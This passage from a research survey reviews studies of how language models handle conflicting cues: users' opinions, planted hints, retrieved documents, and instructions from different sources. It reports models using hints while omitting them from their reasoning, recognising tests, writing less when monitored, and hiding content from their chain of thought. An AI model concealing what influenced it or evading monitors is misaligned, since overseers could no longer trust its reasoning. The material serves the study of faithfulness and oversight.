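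There are still good reasons to keep the word. The user influences the model more than a stranger or a friend who offers equally little support for the claim, so general openness to new information does not fully explain the behaviour. The audience experiment is also consistent with the usual account of how the behaviour arose. If raters rewarded agreement during training, the model may have acquired a habit of agreeing whether or not the user will see the answer. Hiding the answer tests whether the model adjusts to its present audience, but provides little evidence about the habit's origin.

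The most direct evidence comes from a condition that Shapira and colleagues used to check their deletions, in which users expressed a wish instead of a belief, with sentences such as "I'd be pleased if you said B". A wish is no evidence about a factual question, but Llama 3.1 8B still gave the answer the user wanted 58% of the time, about as often as it went along with ordinary opinions and doubts. Qwen 2.5 7B did so 74% of the time, compared with 51% for opinions and doubts. Deleting the 1,000 weights reduced the rates for wishes to 39% and 36%, so the weights that help a model use a textbook also help it give users the answers they want.

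These are small models, and they may have treated the wish as an instruction or chosen the option just because it was mentioned. A useful control would replace the user's wish with someone else's, such as "my friend hopes the answer is B". If that shifted the answers just as much, the mention of an option would explain the result better than a tendency to please the user.

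## A planted hint against the model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers hope to supervise models by reading this reasoning, but that only works if it mentions what affected the answer. A cue conflict can test whether it does. If a model answers C to a question without a hint and B when the prompt hints at B, the hint probably caused the change, and the reasoning should mention it.

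Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 13 kinds of reasoning problems. Some prompts included a user's suggested answer, and others began with solved examples in which the right answer was always option A. These hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible explanations for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 of these explanations and found only one that mentioned the hint.

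### From switches to a disclosure rate

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues turned the test into a score in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, then answers it again with a hint that favours a different option. The researchers keep only the items where the model switches to the hinted option. Another language model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The *disclosure rate*, which most papers call faithfulness, is the share of switches with such an acknowledgement.

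Some switches have nothing to do with the hint, because models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Chen and colleagues estimate how many by counting switches to options that the hint did not favour. Let *n* be the number of options, *p* the share of items where the model switches to the hinted option, and *q* the share where it switches to any other option. Leaving out the original answer and the hinted one, there are *n* − 2 other options. If random switches spread evenly, each of these receives *q* ÷ (*n* − 2), and the hinted option should receive as many by chance. This gives:

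share of switches due to the hint = 1 − *q* ÷ ((*n* − 2) × *p*)

corrected disclosure rate = raw disclosure rate ÷ share of switches due to the hint

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 200 and to one of the other two options on 60. Each of those two receives 30 switches on average, so about 30 of the 200 switches to the hinted option are probably random. The share due to the hint is 1 − 0.06 ÷ (2 × 0.2) = 85%. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 51 of the 200 cases, the raw rate is 25.5%, and the corrected rate, which cannot exceed 100%, is 25.5% ÷ 0.85 = 30%.

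The correction is approximate. A strong hint also attracts answers that would otherwise have switched to the other options, so *q* may understate the randomness. Random switches may also be spread unevenly across the options. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* found in 2024 that weak models' preference for particular answers had distorted a different measure of unfaithfulness. *CRoS* (2026) instead makes chance matches unlikely by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by hinting only at wrong answers.

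Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hints: an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata, a grading script that revealed the expected answer, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a lack of space does not easily explain the omissions.

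### Twelve open-weight models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave more explicit versions of these hints to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each hint in turn. The hints always favoured a wrong option. The five hints that added text to the prompt produced 10,276 switches.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, rather than just mentioning it. By this standard, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of switches, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's rate was only weakly related to its size. The table also gives the results of a second method, which counts any reasoning that contains a phrase such as "the professor suggested" as disclosure and sends the rest to a panel of three models.

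| Hint | Source of the hinted answer | Switches | Disclosed, by Sonnet | Disclosed, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | a Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | an answer-key tag in the prompt | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader hacking | the automated grader's key | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
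| Unethical information | unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Sonnet's count, models disclosed the last two hints most often, although these involve cheating. One would expect the opposite if models left out hints to hide misconduct. Chen and colleagues, however, found lower rates for these two hints, 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% for DeepSeek-R1. The difference may come from the wording, since Young's unethical hint included an explicit instruction to use the information.

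Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and its overall disclosure rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

Models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt required models to select exactly one option, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

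### Hints that do not win

The test discards every item where the model keeps its answer. A hint might raise the probability of the hinted option from 5% to 45% without changing the answer, or make a model more confident in an answer it already preferred. The hint influenced the model in both cases, but the disclosure rate excludes them.

Leaving these items out makes sense because, without a switch, a judge can't tell whether the reasoning omits an influence or there was none to mention. Researchers could include smaller effects by measuring how far the hint shifts the probability of each option, as Atwell and colleagues did for users' opinions. That requires either many samples per question or access to the model's probabilities.

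The rate can also rise when a model follows fewer hints, even if its reasoning is no more open about them. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a system can score 100% by removing the hint whenever the explanation does not cite it as a reason. The model then returns to its original answer, so there is no undisclosed switch to count.

A model with a higher disclosure rate can also have more undisclosed switches, if it switches more often. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 68.3% of its 1,308 switches, and Seed-1.6-Flash disclosed 39.7% of its 612. But Qwen followed a hint without disclosing it in about 415 of 2,490 attempts (16.7%), compared with about 369 (14.8%) for Seed, which makes Qwen slightly worse for someone worried about hidden influences.

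### Whether silence means concealment

Reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than deceptive. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that no short text can list everything that influenced a large network, so an omission does not show that the rest of the reasoning is false.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. When the models switched to the hinted answer, they failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. The researchers then sampled 128 responses per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* hint-following responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance was nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16, but below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares,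 increasing *k* made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. The inference is weak, because the chance of at least one mention in *k* attempts must rise with *k* if the model ever mentions the hint. A model that mentions it only 13% of the time has about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87^16). The researchers reply that random mentions would have produced similar growth for every kind of hint. But if a model almost never mentions black squares, random mentions would also produce almost no growth for that hint. The experiment shows that Gemma can report a professor's influence, but a person who reads a single response will still usually miss it.

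Their second argument is stronger. They separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning, by combining questions and reasoning from different runs:

direct effect = P(hinted question, original reasoning) − P(plain question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(plain question, new reasoning) − P(plain question, original reasoning)

Here P is the probability of the hinted answer, and the new reasoning is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose P is 5% with the plain question and the original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises P to 30%, so the direct effect is 25 points. Keeping the plain question but switching to the new reasoning raises P from 5% to 45%, so the indirect effect is 40 points.

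For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore contributed to the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on two sets of questions, and smaller for Llama 3 8B on two. For the larger Qwen3 32B, reasoning written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

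Whether such reasoning is faithful depends on what a reader needs from it. It accurately represents one step in the process, because the model did use these arguments, but it misleads anyone who wants to know why the model argued for B. A supervisor looking for improper influences needs to know why, and an indirect effect does not show that.

The judge in this study was also poor. It agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated two other tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions. In one of them, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed.

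None of these experiments shows that a model knew the hint had influenced its answer and chose not to mention it. A low disclosure rate means that the model's reasoning does not reliably record such influences, whatever the cause.

### What counts as a mention

Suppose a model writes, "The professor suggests B, but let me work it out," and then gives an argument for B. A judge who checks only whether the model mentions the hint will count this as disclosure, but a judge who checks whether the reasoning depends on the hint may not, because the model presents B as the result of its own work.

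A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compared three methods on the same 10,276 switches. The disclosure rate was 74.4% with the list of phrases alone, 82.6% with the phrases and panel together, and 69.7% with Sonnet. The last two methods disagreed most about the professor's hint. In 883 of its 2,034 switches, only the phrases and panel found a disclosure, and in two, only Sonnet did. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of these 2,034 switches, barely more than the 53.7% expected by chance, given how often each found a disclosure.

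The choice of method also changes which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by phrases and panel, with 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet as the judge, with 68.3%. Young does not name a correct method and recommends reporting the range across several, but the purpose can help decide. The looser standard is appropriate if any mention of a suspicious hint is enough to prompt an investigation, but the stricter one is necessary if the reader will take the reasoning as an explanation of the answer.

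### Influences that nobody planted

A planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, is an unusual influence because it occupies one sentence and names one answer. Vaguer influences, such as the phrasing of a question or an association from training, may shape ordinary answers, and a model might report these more or less often than it reports a hint.

Some evidence points to the same problem without hints. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found in 2025 that models sometimes answered "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, with a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests something other than the arguments decided the answers.

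Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, developed measures that don't need a planted hint. One estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the model's internal representation of each word, then calculates what share of the total sensitivity comes from the prompt:

direct reliance on the prompt = sensitivity to the prompt ÷ sensitivity to the prompt, reasoning and answer together

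A high value suggests that the model takes its answer directly from the prompt rather than from its reasoning. To check the measures, the researchers compared them with disclosure rates on a set of difficult science questions. Four frontier models served as judges. Qwen3 8B disclosed the hint in 89.4% of switches and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B in 54.3%. As expected, Qwen relied less directly on the prompt than DeepSeek did.

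Two models are too few for a convincing check, because any measure has an even chance of ranking them in the expected order by luck. Another measure, based on how much the answer changed when the model could not use its reasoning, ranked them in the wrong order. The agreement is also weak evidence about vaguer influences, because the check used hints.

Jia and colleagues also ran training experiments, which are more informative about ordinary reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. As ordinary training progressed, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. They also tried a method in which only the reasoning part of each response directly affects the weight updates. With this method, the reasoning reflected the hint, at least implicitly, in about 90% of the cases where the model followed it. Models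 trained with the two methods followed wrong hints at similar rates and solved ordinary problems equally well. So training without hints can change whether a model discloses them, and a model's dominance score for hints does not predict its disclosure rate.

Training that rewards following a hint can widen the gap between how often a model uses the hint and how often it discloses it. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing hinted wrong answers, the models learned to choose them almost every time, but in most of the experiments they disclosed the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

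### When the model recognises the test

A planted hint may also reveal to the model that it is in an experiment. Real questions rarely come with a leaked answer key. Young's grader hint refers to "the automated grading system for this evaluation", and the questions came from two well-known public benchmarks.

Recent models are good at recognising such material. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which from real use. For a randomly chosen pair of one test record and one real record, the weakest models rated the test record as more likely to be a test about 76% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families.

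This measures what models can do when asked, not how often they suspect a test unprompted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some evidence on how often they do. Its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

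Such remarks are more common in some settings than in others. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few in its test environments, though a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore treats recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it as three separate things.

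The evidence that models act on their awareness of being tested is mixed. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an analysis of the model's internal state linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Studies that intervene directly have produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which strengthening or weakening test awareness inside models changed their safety-related behaviour, though the direction varied between models. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

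Whether a model discloses a hint may change more easily than its answers do. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching (also reported by 凤凰网). In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Recent models also need written reasoning less. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model with these abilities could use a hint without writing anything about it.

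A model that suspects it is being tested could disclose hints more or less often than it otherwise would. It might mention the hint because it expects someone to check, or leave it out because it treats the hint as part of the exercise. It might also refuse to follow a hint that it would have followed in ordinary use, which would exclude that item from the disclosure rate.

The same difficulty affects any planted conflict that looks artificial, because the signs of a test become a third cue that is weaker or absent in the version without the conflict. A difference between the two versions may then come from the hint or from the model suspecting a test. To separate these causes, researchers could add a control that looks just as artificial but favours no answer, such as an empty answer-key tag. They could also ask the model afterwards, in a separate conversation, how likely each item is to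 be a test, and check whether disclosure changes with its answer.

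## Retrieved documents against memory and the user's prompt

Many AI products use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means they search a database or the web before answering and add what they find to the model's prompt. The added text can contradict the model's *stored knowledge*, which is what the model would answer from its weights alone. Either may be wrong, since stored knowledge goes out of date and retrieved pages can contain errors.

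### Building the conflict

Researchers build these conflicts from each model's own answers. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, first ask a question with no supporting text and record the answer. They then ask again, adding a statement that contradicts that answer. If a model answers that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, the statement might name London. They classify the second answer by whether it matches the first answer, the statement, or neither, regardless of whether it is correct. A model that repeats a wrong answer therefore still counts as following its stored knowledge.

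The same steps work for programming. Bae and colleagues had three small Llama models write code, then told them that a function in it was out of date. The models usually kept the function, though the two larger ones dropped it more often than the smallest. But on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, the larger models were more likely to keep their first answers.

Following a false prompt shows that a model prefers the prompt to its memory only if the model knows the true answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on false statements about capitals, book authors and other facts. The smaller models almost never named the true author after reading a false statement, but several of them could not name any of the authors without the statement either, so their answers are not evidence of a preference for the prompt. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze,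 2025) avoided this problem by keeping only questions on which a model took the same position across several phrasings and rejected the alternative.

The model also doesn't depend on the document for the questions that remain after this check, because it answers them consistently without one. If it still gives the document's answer when the document conflicts with its memory, it is favoring the document over a source that was sufficient by itself.

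A large share of answers can match neither source. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models read misleading passages. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted name, 4.3% were correct and 36.2% were something else. The usual ratio would leave out that last group and give the passage a score of 93%.

Even an irrelevant passage can change a model's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which models given irrelevant passages disregarded their stored answer more than 60% of the time. An unrelated passage of the same length is therefore a good control.

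### A swapped name or a coherent passage

In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by replacing the answer in a passage with another name of the same kind. Their score is calculated like shape bias, with the original and substituted names in place of shape and texture.

According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, the models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues instead had a language model write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. When models were given only this passage, they gave its answer about 96% of the time.

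Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence. Swapping one name leaves the rest of a passage unchanged, so a passage that names London as Poland's capital may still describe a city on the Vistula. The altered passage contains evidence for both answers, much as the textures in the 2019 images contained pieces of outlines. Xie and colleagues' own comparison supports this explanation, because their models followed coherent passages far more often than passages with swapped names. The 47% and 96% figures are not directly comparable, however, since the earlier study used older models that had been fine-tuned to answer questions.

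Fouilhé and colleagues compared a single false sentence with a passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) that elaborated the same claim. The passage made the false answer more likely in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19). To test whether length alone could explain this, they put unrelated prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. Adding 128 tokens of this prose raised the share of answers that followed the false sentence from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B, an older model. In newer model families the effect was inconsistent, and the added prose lowered the share by up to 28 points in Qwen3 and 39 in Ministral. For these newer models, the coherent passage's content probably matters more than its length. The experiment doesn't test Longpre's swapped names, though, because a single false sentence contains no leftover evidence for the true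 answer.

Changing the wording from a plain question to "Of course, the capital of Poland is" had an even larger effect, a 95-percentage-point change in how often Qwen3 14B gave the stored answer. Results from a single wording are therefore weak evidence of how strongly a model favours its stored knowledge in general.

Some conflicts still mislead recent models most of the time. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer in 49.6% of cases and the misleading one in 40.4%. True answers therefore made up 55% of the two combined, compared with 14% to 45% for the other frontier models. In a related test on Qwen3 models, most of the effect came from misleading solved examples in the prompt.

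### How wrong the document is

A graded design varies the size of the conflict. In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou altered the answer in a document by different amounts. A drug dose, for example, could be slightly wrong or ten times too high. They also recorded the probability the model assigned to its first answer. Models adopted the document's answer less often when it was further from their first answer, and when they had assigned that first answer a higher probability.

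The first pattern resembles the experiments with flashes and sounds, in which the flash influenced people less when it was further from the sound. A graded test shows roughly how large an error must be before a model starts to reject the document, which a single average can't show. Two models could both follow half of the documents, but one might reject only absurd doses while the other rejects documents regardless of the size of the error.

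Kevin Du and colleagues (2024) proposed two scores that measure changes in probability, so a passage can have a measurable effect even if the model's top answer stays the same. *Persuasion* describes a passage, and *susceptibility* describes a question about a particular person, place or thing:

persuasion of a passage = sum over answers of P(answer given the passage) × log₂(P(answer given the passage) ÷ P(answer))

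susceptibility = average persuasion over all passages

Here P(answer) is the answer's average probability across the passages. Suppose a model reads one of two equally likely passages about France. After the passage that names Paris as the capital, it gives Paris a probability of 100%. After the one that names Rome, it gives Paris 70% and Rome 30%. The averages are 85% and 15%, so:

persuasion of the Paris passage = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.85) = 0.23 bits

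persuasion of the Rome passage = 0.7 × log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.85) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.15) = 0.10 bits

The susceptibility is the average of the passages' scores, 0.17 bits. For an obscure country, the model might always give whichever of two capitals the passage names. Each passage would then score 1 bit, so the susceptibility would also be 1 bit. Du and colleagues found that models were less susceptible on familiar subjects.

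Neither score measures which source the model's answer followed. In the example, the true passage scores higher than the false one because it moves the probabilities further from their average.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, use "persuasion" differently. Their persuasion rate is the share of wrong stored answers that a correct passage fixes, and their stubborn rate is the share of correct stored answers that survive a false passage. Across six models and ten languages, the persuasion rate was 81.0% and the stubborn rate 13.4% on questions about particular people and things, so the models accepted errors as readily as corrections. On yes-or-no questions that required reasoning, the stubborn rate was 28.4%. The format may explain part of this increase, because a model that answers a yes-or-no question at random will often repeat its first answer.

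How often a fact changes may also affect whether a model defers to a document. The keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change or are in dispute, even though changeable facts are where one would want a model to defer to documents. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect for mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. A subject's popularity predicted resistance, but the number of edits to its database entry did not.

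### When the task decides which source should win

In most of these experiments, the prompt does not specify which source the model should use. Sun and colleagues used the same conflicts in five tasks with different right answers. In one task, the model had to copy a sentence from the passage. In three others, it had to answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, or report both views. In the fifth, it received two contradictory passages and had to discuss both.

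The passages either agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, the plausible alternative was the gravity of Mars and the absurd one was a dance party. The plausible alternatives came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model that adopted one had used the wrong source but had not necessarily given a false answer.

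When GPT-5.2 had to use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When it had to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd contradiction than with an agreeing passage. Conflict reduced accuracy on both tasks, even though the instructions named the right source, but it had little effect on copying.

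Repeating the passage helped models use it when the task required it. When they were supposed to ignore the passage, repeating it distracted them less than adding an explanation did. However, when a task called for both views and models still made errors, they tended to favour the answer that appeared more often.

When a model scores the answers, its own stored knowledge can also distort the results. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether free-text answers matched a reference answer. Its agreement with a person was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two people. In one case, the model under test had correctly reported a passage's advice to treat toothache with motor oil, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A judge that makes this error would undercount answers that follow a false document.

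Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they compared three different situations, or "regimes". In the first, a model sees only a document, and the document's quality matters most. In the second, the conversation also includes the model's own answer, and the most important factor is how well the model knows the fact. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

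Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions and contradicted the answer to each with a single false sentence. In the second condition, the model's own answer appeared as its previous turn in the conversation. The last two conditions used 100 of the questions. The table shows how often the models followed the false sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
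|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

Instructions had the largest effect. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always followed the sentence by default but rarely did when told to use their own knowledge, so their default behavior is weak evidence of whether they can resist a false document. The subject's popularity mattered in the second condition, where Claude followed the sentence for 95% of the obscure subjects and 72% of the famous ones.

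The prompt in the second condition added the words "New source disagrees", so the model's earlier answer may not be the only cause of the lower rates. DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of these conversations, so much of its drop does not reflect a return to stored knowledge. The explanation for the first regime is based on earlier studies, because this experiment did not vary the quality of the document.

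The results also seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that models often failed to use the right source. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Jeripity Venkata's sentence stated the answer outright, while Sun and colleagues used full passages and multiple-choice questions. The instruction to use stored knowledge also came with a warning that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues found that stronger instructions changed overall accuracy but left the pattern across passages the same.

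Telling a model to verify documents against its own knowledge, as Jeripity Venkata suggests, can lead it to accept a false document. *FutureBench* (2026) describes a question about Joe Biden's nominee for US health secretary, with a passage that falsely named Julian Castro. o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra with and without the passage, but switched to Castro when told to verify. When the researchers asked o4-mini to explain its answer in 31 other cases selected for the same pattern, it never mentioned the conflict.

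Another approach is to have the model report the disagreement. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a system that can present the document's answer and the model's own side by side. The system warned of a conflict on 50% of the remaining wrong answers with Qwen and 38% with Llama. It also gave false alarms on 13% of the questions where the document was right with Qwen and 14% with Llama.

### A user's claim against a document

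When a user's claim contradicts a document, the model has to weigh two outside sources as well as its stored knowledge. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. They worded the claims similarly, changing only whether a claim came from the user or a document. Each question appeared in 13 versions: one without a claim, four with a claim from one source, and eight with claims from both, in either order.

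The researchers estimated how much a correct claim from the user multiplied the odds of a correct answer, and divided that by the same figure for a document. The ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, so the document had more influence in those cases. The average ratio was 0.895. Such ratios can make a small difference look large. For GPT-4o on common-sense questions, a correct claim multiplied the odds by 7.9 if it came from the user and by 10.5 if it came from a document, a ratio of 0.75. Starting from even odds, the model would be correct 89% of the time with the user's claim and 91% with the document's.

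The difference between users and documents was larger for wrong claims than for correct ones. On average, models kept a correct answer 41% of the time when a user contradicted it and 31% when a document did. They accepted correct claims at similar rates, 87% from users and 90% from documents. The preference for documents seems to come partly from later stages of training, since Llama models favoured the user before these stages (an average ratio of 1.19) and documents afterwards (0.85).

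*LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* reports the opposite preference in six models, which tended to favour information from the user over information from a database, even when the user was wrong. The results may differ because the two studies used different models and tasks, or because of where each claim appeared in the prompt.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, moved the same false note around a prompt to measure the effect of its position. The 300 main questions were ones that the model, Qwen3.5 27B, reliably answered correctly. Without a note, it erred about 1% of the time. A bare note such as "The answer is B" raised the error rate to 10.9% when placed in the system message, which comes before the question, and to 21.7% when placed after the answer options. Adding a persuasive false argument reversed the pattern. The model then erred on 67.2% of questions when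 the note came just before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options. Moving a note from the end of the system message to the start of the user's message, which barely changes its position, changed the error rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

Documents often come before the question and contain arguments, while users often make bare claims next to it. If a comparison keeps these positions, an effect of position could look like a preference between sources. Li, Chu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by putting both claims before the question and reversing their order.

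In Ni's experiment, attributing a note to an authority instead of another participant also raised errors, by about 10 points when the note had no argument and about 25 when it had one. This agrees with the finding that models follow credible sources more than they follow users. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that a sentence endorsing a wrong option misled models more than one offering evidence for it, so a claim can influence a model without any support.

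Models differ widely in how much they defer to such labels. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), Abhinav Rajeev Kumar and Paras Chopra added a note from a "verified source" that contradicted a correct answer. Ni reports that the note changed 45% of Qwen3.5 27B's correct answers but fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. As with Claude Opus 5, Gemini's low figure could reflect a general reluctance to change its answers. Kumar and Chopra also argue that deference to a source and agreement with a user are not interchangeable, so a model that scores low on one may not score low on the other.

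Ni's results suggest another explanation for Jeripity Venkata's second regime. On questions that Qwen answered correctly only some of the time, showing the model its own earlier reasoning and answer reduced the effect of a bare false note by 22.3 points. The reduction was 22.2 points when the same text was attributed to another participant. An earlier answer may therefore protect a model by supplying evidence for that answer rather than through the model's commitment to it. Earlier reasoning also protected wrong answers. A bare correct note fixed 80% of them when the model saw no earlier reasoning, but only 23% when it did.

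### Memory heads and context heads

Researchers have also looked for the components, mostly attention heads, that determine whether a model answers from stored knowledge or from the prompt. In 2023 Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick identified some heads that promoted the stored capital of a country and others that promoted the false capital in the prompt. By changing the strength of a single head, they made a model give the prompt's answer 88% of the time. In 2024 Zhuoran Jin and colleagues described similar "memory heads" and "context heads", and shifted models towards one source by removing the heads associated with the other.

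These results suggested that each head had a fixed role. In 2025 Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong found that heads could switch roles after a slight change in the conflict, and that the effects of changing several heads do not always add up. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

Li, Chen and Tong's explanation is that many influential heads carry information from both sources at once. Suppose a head adds 3 units of support for London, the prompt's answer, and 2.5 for Warsaw, the stored one. Removing the head makes Warsaw more likely, so it looks like a context head. If a different passage changes its contributions to 3 and 3.5, removing it makes London more likely, so it looks like a memory head. The label depends only on the small gap between two large contributions, just as a conflict score depends only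 on the gap between two cues.

Probes also generalise poorly from one kind of conflict to another. Bae and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would follow stored knowledge or the prompt. The probes worked well on the kind of task they were trained on. Probes trained on factual questions and tested on code mostly scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although accuracy reached 81% in one layer of the largest model.

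## Contradictory instructions from different sources

An agent can receive one instruction from the company that runs it and a contradictory one from its user or from a web page it has opened. Designers usually decide in advance which source the model should follow, whereas either source may be right when a retrieved document contradicts what the model has learned. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed that models should prioritize system messages, which contain the developer's instructions, over user messages, and user messages over tool output, which may include text written by strangers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore a lower-ranked instruction when it contradicts a higher-ranked one.

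Models identify the source of a message by its *chat role*, a tag that marks it as coming from the system, developer, user or a tool. The role alone does not determine whether a message contains an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks when a company will release its next product. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is only information to report. If the user wants the agent to answer new emails, the question becomes a request, which may conflict with a system message that forbids sharing project details.

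### How often models respect the ranking

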